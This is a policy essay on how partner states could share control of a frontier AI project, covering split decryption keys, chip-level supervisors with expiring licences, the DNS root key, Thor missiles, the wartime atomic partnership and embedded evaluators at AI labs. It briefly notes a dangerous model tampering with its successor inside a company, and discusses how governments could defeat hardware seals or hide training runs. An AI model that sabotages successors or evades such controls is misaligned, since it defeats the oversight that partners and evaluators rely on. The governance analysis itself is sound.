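A more practical possibility is to divide the model itself. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design in which each participant runs only some of the model's layers and passes the results on, so the full weights never exist in one place. The pieces also change over time so that the model keeps working but nobody can combine pieces taken at different times. If the founders used this design, each token would have to pass through data centres in several countries, which would be slow but much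 faster than encrypted computation. However, the United States would have to accept running only some of the layers, and a single partner could halt the model by switching off its part unless another held a spare copy.

### The internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of the root key of the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the system's answers, and the chain of signatures begins with this key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in special hardware at two secure sites in the United States.

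Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of each site's seven outside officers must take part before the hardware will use the key. IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root. The signing ceremonies are held quarterly, according to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). The organisers try to have at least four officers present in case one cannot complete the task (IANA, *Key Ceremony Roles*). Another seven people hold recovery cards, and five of them would have to travel to a site to rebuild the key from backups after a disaster.

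Staff of ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root records, cannot be key-holders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current officers for the eastern site from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. A Chinese engineer has held a recovery card since 2010, and a Russian was an officer until 2023. Foreigners took part even before the US government gave up its oversight of the root in 2016.

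The arrangement protects well against a dishonest employee and gives outsiders a reason to trust the system, but it was not built to withstand the host government. The officers carry keys to safe-deposit boxes, but the boxes and the smart cards inside them stay at the site. All the cards have the same PIN, which the policy publishes. Soldiers could probably drill open the boxes and get everything they needed without any officer. The host could also keep foreign officers out by refusing them visas. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells officers to maintain a US visa if they need one. Partners in an AI project should keep their key shares in their own countries and send them electronically.

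### The Thor missiles

The closest precedent between governments is the agreement on Thor missiles, which the United States supplied to Britain from 1958. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes concerning the Supply of Intermediate Range Ballistic Missiles* (1958) required both governments to agree to any launch. Britain owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads. The agreement ran for at least five years, after which either side could end it on six months' notice.

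*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Neither government was supposed to be able to fire alone. A separate agreement in June 1958 set out how the two leaders would consult before a launch, and their successors repeatedly updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*. They had little reason to abandon it, because neither government was likely to want a nuclear war without the other.

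The two-key system was less reliable than it looked. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and engineers had to modify all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles in a crisis. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch and the rest of the crew was British.

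Convenience also weakened the safeguards. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, but preparing a missile would then have taken up to 57 hours. A missile with its warhead already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes, so the governments decided in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently. An adviser warned the US Secretary of State that American custody would then amount to little more than holding one of the two keys. An AI project would face similar pressure to keep its best model decrypted and ready to use.

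During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 missiles made ready to launch within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. He broke no rule, because the American key controlled only the final step. A split key for model weights would likewise leave the operator free to do everything before decryption, including training the next model.

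### Choosing the quorum

Shamir warned that if every member has a veto, the group can become paralysed. A lower quorum reduces this risk but makes it easier for one member to capture the rest. With one share for each of nine founders, the choices look like this:

| Quorum | Partners the United States would need | Refusals that would block decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
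| 9 | 8 | 1 |

With a quorum of five, the United States and its four intelligence partners could decrypt the weights without any of the chip-making countries. If all nine founders had to take part, one government could stop the project by changing its mind or losing its share of the key. Forethought's proposed quorum of six is a reasonable compromise, but four of the smaller founders could still blackmail the others by refusing to help decrypt the weights. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% of the equity equally, these four would hold 7.5%, against 52% for the United States, which would therefore lose about seven dollars of profit for every dollar they lost while the model stayed locked. They could afford to hold out for cheaper access or a larger share of the profits, although the United States could retaliate in other ways.

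Different quorums for different purposes might help, as with the root key, where three of seven people suffice for routine use and five of seven for recovery. Founders could require five members to run an already approved model and seven to release its weights. But this depends on sealed hardware, because an operator that can copy whatever it runs needs only the lower quorum to get the weights.

A leader might capture shares without persuading whole governments, for example by threatening one partner's trade, bribing an official in another and stealing a third share. Each country could make this harder by splitting its own share again, for instance between its government and its highest court. Members can also replace all the shares regularly without changing the key, and Shamir points out that a thief then cannot combine old shares with new ones. But six old shares from the same set would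 still open the file, and if a country leaves the project, nobody can be sure that it has destroyed its share.

### Permission and the power to stop

With a split key, a leader cannot decrypt a stored model until enough partners agree. Once the machines have decrypted the weights, however, the partners can no longer use the key to withdraw their consent. A kill switch lets partners stop a running model, but the model keeps running until someone intervenes.

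Permission that expires would provide some of both. Root-key signatures last no more than 21 days, and officers normally cannot prepare them more than about six months ahead. If the officers stopped meeting, the signatures would eventually run out. IANA's policy allows the operator to stockpile signatures further ahead if it fears future ceremonies will be impossible. This is a useful precaution, but it also makes a refusal less effective. For an AI model, sealed machines could erase the key every week unless six founders renewed it. This would give the founders time to settle a dispute before the model stopped, but the chips would have to enforce the deadline.

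Soldiers who seized a data centre while the weights were encrypted would still need key shares held in at least five foreign capitals. If they seized it while the model was running, they would only need to get past the hardware seals before the key expired.

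## Shared control built into chips and data centres

If a government holds the machines, a key that expires every week restrains it only if the machines themselves enforce the deadline. In April 2025, in three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency, researchers proposed hardware that would do this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, which puts a small supervising computer beside each advanced AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant case. Several states could then agree on rules for the chips that would still apply in a building only one of them controlled.

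### A supervisor beside each chip

The supervising computer, or guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. Instructions and data pass through it in both directions, so it can record what the chip does, encrypt outgoing data and block work that breaks the rules. It also holds a secret key for signing statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. Another government could check the signature without learning anything else about the model.

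Sensors in the case detect attempts to open it. A separate circuit then erases the secret key and any confidential data, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. Without this last step, an owner could break the supervisor, keep a working chip and ignore the rules. The circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The processor can enforce only rules about the computation itself. It can count operations, but it cannot detect whether a model that finds software flaws is helping to repair or exploit them, or which country benefits from the answers. Using it to stop the leading state from training a model without permission would therefore be easier than using it to make that state share one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report, considers a rule under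 which chips would not run a new model until other states had received it. This would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow agent.

### How the chips would stop a forbidden training run

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^27 operations without the partners' approval, and an American laboratory wants to do one twice that size. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several methods that together could detect the run.

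The laboratory first submits a plan listing the chips it will use and the calculations they will perform. The guarantee processors add up the operations and check for a permit with enough partner signatures. There is none, so the job does not start.

The laboratory then tries to disguise the run as five separate jobs of 4 × 10^26 operations, each of which continues training the model from the previous one. The first job is within the limit and starts normally. Each chip begins with a new identity number and a counter at zero. When a chip sends results to another, it attaches a list of all the chips that contributed to them and how many operations each had performed. The receiving chip merges this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so it does not count the same work twice when results travel back and forth. Even with a million chips, the list would take up only about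 30 megabytes.

When the first job ends, a signed certificate of the total operations used so far is attached to the model. The second job therefore starts at 4 × 10^26 operations and the third at 8 × 10^26. Halfway through the third job, the total reaches 10^27 and the processors block the next operation.

The laboratory might instead discard the certificate and present the half-trained model as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processors could require an auditor to confirm where any large amount of outside data came from, or make the laboratory wait before using it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10^26 operations and the wait is three months, so a laboratory would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations this way.

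### Signing a change of rules

The limit would need to change as AI advanced, so the manufacturer would give each guarantee processor the public keys of the states entitled to approve new rules. A state would approve an update by signing it with its matching private key. The processor would install the update only if it had enough valid signatures.

*International Security Applications* suggests making a few major states or blocs the approvers and requiring all of them to sign any new rule. Each set of rules would last about three months, after which the chips would lock unless they received another set. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. The leading state could therefore veto a stricter rule, but it could not relax the existing rules alone or shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

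The United States would probably like a two-thirds vote less. Other states could combine to slow down a type of chip used mainly by Americans, or to force the United States to share its technology. States that did not know who would be ahead might accept that risk, but the United States already knows it is ahead. An update can also change who approves later updates, so the treaty would have to stop the majority from voting a member out.

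The power to extend old rules also creates a loophole, because a majority could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. A possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature and cannot approve two conflicting sets of rules, but nobody had worked out the details by 2025.

### Licences that run out

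Partners could also require each chip to have a licence that they renew every week or month. If they stopped renewing it, the chip would stop working once the licence expired, without any signal from outside. A kill switch needs a signal, and Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip's owner can block it because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

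A kill switch also requires a foreign leader to act, perhaps within minutes and on uncertain evidence, and to take the blame for the damage. With a licence, the leader only has to withhold a signature. But licensed chips may stop when nobody has broken a promise, for instance if a cyberattack disables the offices that issue the licences.

Renewal does not require an internet connection. An official could carry the licence into the building, or a one-way link could bring licences in without letting any data out. But the licence has to last long enough for ordinary delays, and a government that seized a data centre just after renewal could use the chips for the whole term. For 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the most it could do is:

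| Length of licence | Operations before the chips stop | Share of a 10^27 training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2% |
| 1 month | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10% |
| 3 months | 3.1 × 10^26 | 31% |

A weekly licence would leave little time to train a new model. It would be much less effective against a government that seized a finished model, since 100,000 chips running AGI for a week could do a great deal of weapons research.

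### Half the data centres abroad

Forethought would give the leadership of every founding country access to the project's kill switches. The founders would still have to decide what the switches did. If they only cut the power, technicians in the host country might restore it within hours or days. If they erased the model's decryption keys, the machines would survive, but the host would need the other founders' help to decrypt the weights again. If they burned out the chips, the host would have to replace them, which could take months or years. This would be the most effective switch, but it might also be the least credible, because partners would be reluctant to destroy chips they had helped to pay for.

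Placing half the data centres abroad gives partners computing capacity that no American order can directly switch off. However, the draft treaty requires only that this half be on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". One country could therefore host all of it, and Washington would need to pressure only one government. Read literally, the clause would even allow this half to be in the United States, which is itself a founding member. The drafters should name several host countries and exclude the United States. Most of the foreign half would also have to be new, because America's allies have few advanced chips of their own.

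If the United States seized its half of the chips, the partners would want to stop those chips and keep their own running. They would need licences for individual chips to do this, because an extension of the general rules would work on any chip that received it, including the seized ones. They would also need the ability to renew the licences for the foreign half without American consent. Otherwise, the United States could shut down the partners' data centres while it took over its own.

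Sealed chips could also give partners lasting use of a model without giving them the weights. The leader would encrypt the model so that only certain chips in a partner's country could run it. The partner could use it privately, and the leader could not take it back, provided the chips' rules always allowed that model to run. The partner could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, which addresses one of the main objections to releasing weights from escrow. But the model would become outdated as quickly as one held in escrow.

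### With soldiers at the door

Suppose a president sends troops into the American data centres the day after the partners have renewed the weekly licences. The soldiers expel the foreign inspectors and cut the outside lines, so no kill signal can arrive. The chips keep working under the old rules for six days, then stop when the licences expire. Until then, engineers can run approved models, but they cannot begin a larger training run because the soldiers have no valid permit.

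The government could then try to defeat the cases. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best existing ones, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters because it affects how long the government would need to free a whole cluster. If specialists could free 100 chips a day, they would need nearly three years to free a cluster of 100,000. If they found a software flaw they could exploit on every chip, they might need only days.

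The government could also use chips that never had a supervisor, or order manufacturers to make new ones. The third flexHEG report acknowledges that a state that can make its own advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement this way, though the others would have time to react. It suggests spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. No country has a complete supply chain for such chips today, but this would help the partners only if Taiwan were willing to refuse an American order.

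### Readiness, cost and older chips

In 2025 most of this existed only as proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG "conceptual" and recommends developing simpler licences alongside it. Some parts were further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, and companies already sell sealed computing, though it may not withstand a determined government.

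Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the main data centres planned for this decade. They suggested an independent development project might cost $10 million to $100 million, very little compared with a frontier training run. If the devices proved easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. Building the mechanism into new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones at the frontier would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer began work. A manufacturer starting in December 2026 would finish this process between August 2030 and late 2034, and the United States could have AGI before then.

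Installing the devices would cost far more than developing them. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI companies would tolerate a 1–2% increase in data centre costs, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $50 billion data centre, 5% would be $2.5 billion. Strong political support might raise the tolerable increase to 20%.

Chips already in use are a further problem. A tenth of the American stock in October 2025 could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about nine months without supervision. *International Security Applications* proposes an international census of such chips based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by inspections and a recall of some chips to add the mechanism. Most of the chips belong to a few large companies, so they are easier to count, but a government could order those companies to falsify their records.

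The manufacturer might be able to add a simple licence requirement to existing chips by updating their built-in software. This would be the quickest solution, but many chips accept such updates only if the manufacturer has signed them. Partners would therefore depend on an American company, and the US government might later order it to remove the requirement.

### Nvidia and the suspicion of backdoors

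On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking technology in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote control. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

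In May 2025 a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking and leave room for remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it lists hospital scanners and air-traffic systems among the uses of its chips and says the chips do not and should not have kill switches.

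A public bill and a company's denial were enough to start this dispute, so a chip that actually had an off-switch would face much greater suspicion. Partners might fear that Washington could secretly bypass the rules, and Washington might fear that a partner could secretly stop American chips. These fears would not be absurd, given that *International Security Applications* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

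To address this, the flexHEG reports propose publishing the design and having experts from each side justify every choice in it. If that were not enough, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and a chip would work only if both processors authorised it. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to run forbidden work. Either bloc could also stop the chip by making its processor withhold authorisation, so this protects against cheating but makes sabotage easier.

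Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. The third report suggests testing about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. A single compromised device might be enough to leak a model, so random testing protects limits on large training runs much better than it protects secrets.

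### Sabotage and coercion

A shutdown switch that works as intended could still be dangerous. If each of nine leaders could stop the project alone, a hacker or blackmailer would need to reach only one of them. Suppose each switch had an independent 1% chance a year of being used wrongfully. The chance of a wrongful shutdown would then be 8.6% a year. If any three leaders had to act together, it would fall below 0.01%. In practice one software flaw might expose all nine switches, so the improvement would be smaller, but it is still a good reason not to let any leader stop the project alone.

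A quorum also makes coercion harder, since threatening one small country would achieve little. Several partners could still withhold renewal together to extract concessions, as they could with a split key. Washington would call this blackmail, but the partners might reply that the treaty was supposed to give them bargaining power. *International Security Applications* acknowledges that such leverage could help to secure a fairer distribution of benefits. The treaty could limit this leverage by listing the breaches that justify a refusal.

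The delay before a licence expires is a further safeguard, as it is with an expiring key. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips without a valid licence could be limited to a short list of permitted work instead of stopping completely. A hospital could then keep using an approved model, while a laboratory could no longer train a new one. But a government that had seized the chips would also benefit from the delay and the list, so partners could use long licences for chips that serve the public and weekly ones for chips that do AI research, and keep the newest models off the list.

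It is harder to guard against a state that secretly frees its own chips while everyone else's remain bound. It could then refuse to sign any change that would help the others catch up. The third report uses a simple model of two rival powers to examine when such a betrayal would pay. If cooperation is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, a state keeps the agreement when:

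value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after defecting first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as sharing and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. If winning is worth twice as much, as it was to the leader who valued sole control at 300 and sharing at 150, the threshold falls to 56%. A leader who had found a way round the rules could easily be that confident. The report therefore concludes that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected a breach.

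That conclusion assumes two rivals that can both race. Most partners in a shared project could not, because they would have too few chips and perhaps no current model. Binding rules would restrict them less than they would restrict the leading state, and they could do little about a breach even if they detected it. They would do better with enforced rules, provided they also had their own data centres to fall back on if those rules failed.

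## Foreign staff inside the project

Partner states could insist on placing their own scientists and engineers inside the project. Staff who work with the project's managers every day might find out if those managers have started planning to do without their partners. Supervised chips can record how many operations a training run uses, but they can't detect such plans.

Foreign staff could help hold a leader to its promise in four ways. They could detect a breach and report it. They could take home enough knowledge for their own countries to continue alone. If the project needed them, losing them would slow a government that tried to seize it. And expelling them would openly insult allied governments, which would make reneging more politically damaging.

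The kind of posting foreign staff need depends on their purpose. A few inspectors could detect a breach if they could go anywhere and ask anything. To carry knowledge home, staff have to do the research themselves, in every important speciality. To slow a seizure, they have to be people the leader cannot quickly replace. The political damage the leader would suffer for breaking the agreement depends less on what the staff do than on whether the leader's own voters and legislators know they are there.

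### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain and the United States tried to share an atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 would make an enormously powerful bomb, and by mid-1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but British officials thought they had the lead and responded coolly. By July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. In January 1943 the Americans cut off most of the information they had been sharing.

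Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore atomic cooperation, and they signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their work, not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to a third country without each other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war. The agreement was secret, and Roosevelt never submitted it to the Senate.

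The British then sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and a few dozen more to other sites, mainly to work on separating uranium. The American project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, but several of the visitors had important jobs. Peierls led a group working on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives, and William Penney studied the effects of the blast. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, later called the British contribution to its work essential. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought British help useful but not vital. He kept the British out of Hanford, in Washington State, where the reactors made plutonium.

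In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note, known as the Hyde Park aide-memoire, at Roosevelt's home in New York State. In it they agreed to full collaboration after the defeat of Japan, for military and commercial purposes, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy. It turned up years afterwards among the papers of his naval aide, apparently because a clerk had thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had something to do with ships.

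### How the promise broke

President Truman signed a vaguer statement in favour of cooperation in November 1945, but in April 1946 he refused to help Britain build an atomic plant. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it a crime to share most atomic information with any other country, punishable by death for the worst offences.

Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement or the Hyde Park note, but they did know about Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the British team in Canada, whose arrest for spying that March strengthened support for strict secrecy. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no act if he had seen the agreement, though he may have said this partly out of politeness. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs, they were appalled and wanted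 to end it. Britain, which depended on American economic aid, gave up its right of consent in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information.

The scientists did not prevent this. They had no breach to detect, because Congress passed the act in public. They could not slow the Americans down, because the bomb already worked and most of the scientists had gone home. Some who remained lost access to papers they had written days earlier, and the last left Los Alamos in April 1947. Their presence also carried little political weight, because few Americans knew what Roosevelt had promised in return for it.

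Schelling observed that the American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet attack, but that the US government could not have ignored the soldiers' deaths. Sending foreign engineers home would create much less pressure. For partners to have any effect on Congress, they would at least need the leading state to publish the agreement and Congress to approve it, so that no later member could claim not to know about it.

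### What the British took home

The British Mission was most useful to Britain after the partnership ended. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Penney led the design. He and his colleagues knew that implosion worked and roughly how to achieve it, and they wrote down what they remembered. On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded a plutonium bomb of about 25 kilotons in a ship off Australia.

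Britain's first test came nearly six years after the decision to build a bomb, and more than seven after the first American test. Much of that time went on the parts of the work that British staff on the American project had not been able to learn or could not take home. Britain had to build uranium works, reactors at Windscale in north-west England, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Its engineers had gained some experience of reactors in Canada, but they had never worked at Hanford, where the United States made its plutonium. The first Windscale reactor did not start until October 1950, and the bomb could not be completed until enough plutonium was ready.

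Nobody knows how long Britain would have taken to build a bomb without what its scientists learned at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union took only four years after the war, but it spent far more and had spies. The experience probably saved Britain years of failed designs, but Britain still had to do the industrial work. A partner in an AI project might likewise learn how to train a frontier model but lack the computing capacity to do it.

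The knowledge also helped Britain rejoin the partnership. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, the United States had less to gain by keeping secrets from it, and the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear cooperation in July 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik a month before the test probably helped as well. By then Britain had been shut out for almost twelve years, which would be a very long time in AI.

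### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and committed communist in the British Mission, had been passing secrets to Moscow since 1941. He reached the United States in December 1943, after Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared its own people. He joined Peierls's group at Los Alamos, and in June 1945 he gave his Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

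Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union in January 1950, while Britain and the United States were discussing a revival of their atomic cooperation, and the talks collapsed. By then he was head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre and had advised William Penney's bomb team, so he had passed American knowledge to Britain as well as to Moscow.

Two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union, so Groves could not have kept the secret just by excluding foreigners. But each foreign scientist added risk, and the leader's critics at home could blame the partnership when something went wrong. A spy could do more damage in an AI project, because anyone with access to the weights could steal the finished product as well as the instructions for making it. The leader would have a good reason to restrict what foreign staff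 could see, but those restrictions would also stop them from detecting a breach of the agreement or learning the work.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them in 2026, though for a different purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

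External evaluators have good reason to want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. A partner state would have the same problem if it saw only the models the leader was ready to share.

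Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

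OpenAI followed on 16 November with short pilots involving four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

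METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what insiders can detect. Over eleven weeks that autumn, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold, something nobody outside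 could have worked out from the public report.

The team also faced limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Partners in a shared project would want such a check more than almost any other, because a leader would have to divert computing power to evade the agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

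### Whom the staff answer to

In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for these redactions. The company declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The British government might already have known the missing information if its own staff had been on the team with a right to report home.

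| | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff sent by a partner government |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The partner, perhaps with a right for the host to object |
| Who can send them home | The company | The host government, at some diplomatic cost |
| Who learns what they found | The public, after redactions | Their own government |
| What they do | Assess safety | Inspect the project or help to build it |
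| What know-how they can pass on | As little as possible | Whatever the treaty allows, plus whatever they remember |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A partner's staff would face similar temptations, and an engineer who accepted a large salary and American citizenship would not bring what they had learned back to the partner country.

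The evaluators' terms contain one idea worth copying. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A treaty could go further and penalize the leader for keeping secrets from foreign staff by counting a refusal as a breach, which might trigger the release of weights from escrow.

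Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would make it harder for a company to remove them, but it would not protect partners from the American government, which could repeal it or decide who qualified as an evaluator. Government agencies could also do the checking, as Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, but an American agency would answer to the president the partners were worried about. The treaty would therefore have to let partners appoint their own evaluators.

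### Whether know-how still travels in people

Penney's team could rebuild a bomb partly because a few dozen people could hold the essential ideas between them. AI may be changing this. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, because the company's model, Claude, wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*). Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. On those figures, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

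People still mattered a great deal in late 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more.

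AI agents that write code could make what a returning engineer remembers more valuable. Suppose the project tried 200 training methods and three worked. An engineer who remembered those three could save a partner from testing the other 197, and AI agents at home could write most of the code. In 1947, Penney had to recruit and train people for the equivalent work.

An engineer who mostly supervises agents may understand less of how the system works, and more of the project's experience will be in logs that nobody has read in full. If AI eventually chooses the experiments as well, foreign staff could go home knowing little more than what the project had achieved. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so partners should probably not count for long on their staff bringing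 home this kind of knowledge.

What foreign staff learn also goes out of date. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1952, but if AI progress moves at twice its old pace, an engineer who left a project a year ago has missed as much progress as used to take two years. Partners would need to keep people inside the project continuously and bring some of them home every few months to laboratories where they could use what they had learned.

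Automation is most harmful to partners who rely on their staff to slow a seizure. In the earlier example, a leader far ahead valued sole control at 300 and sharing at 150, and lost 20 by reneging. For the loss of foreign staff to deter that leader on its own, it would have to reduce the value of sole control to 170. Losing a few engineers could have that effect only if they were nearly irreplaceable, and the leader could prepare by giving each of them a local deputy. AI agents that had worked alongside the engineers for a year might be able to replace them without any deputies.

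### Moving the real work elsewhere

A leader could evade the agreement without expelling anyone. The joint laboratory could keep improving last year's model, with foreign staff at every meeting, while a smaller team trained the next one at a military site. Groves did something similar openly when he kept the British out of Hanford.

Staff might still infer secret work from what was missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Engineers in a joint AI project might notice that senior colleagues had stopped coming to work, that new chips never arrived, or that a model had improved without any training run they knew about.

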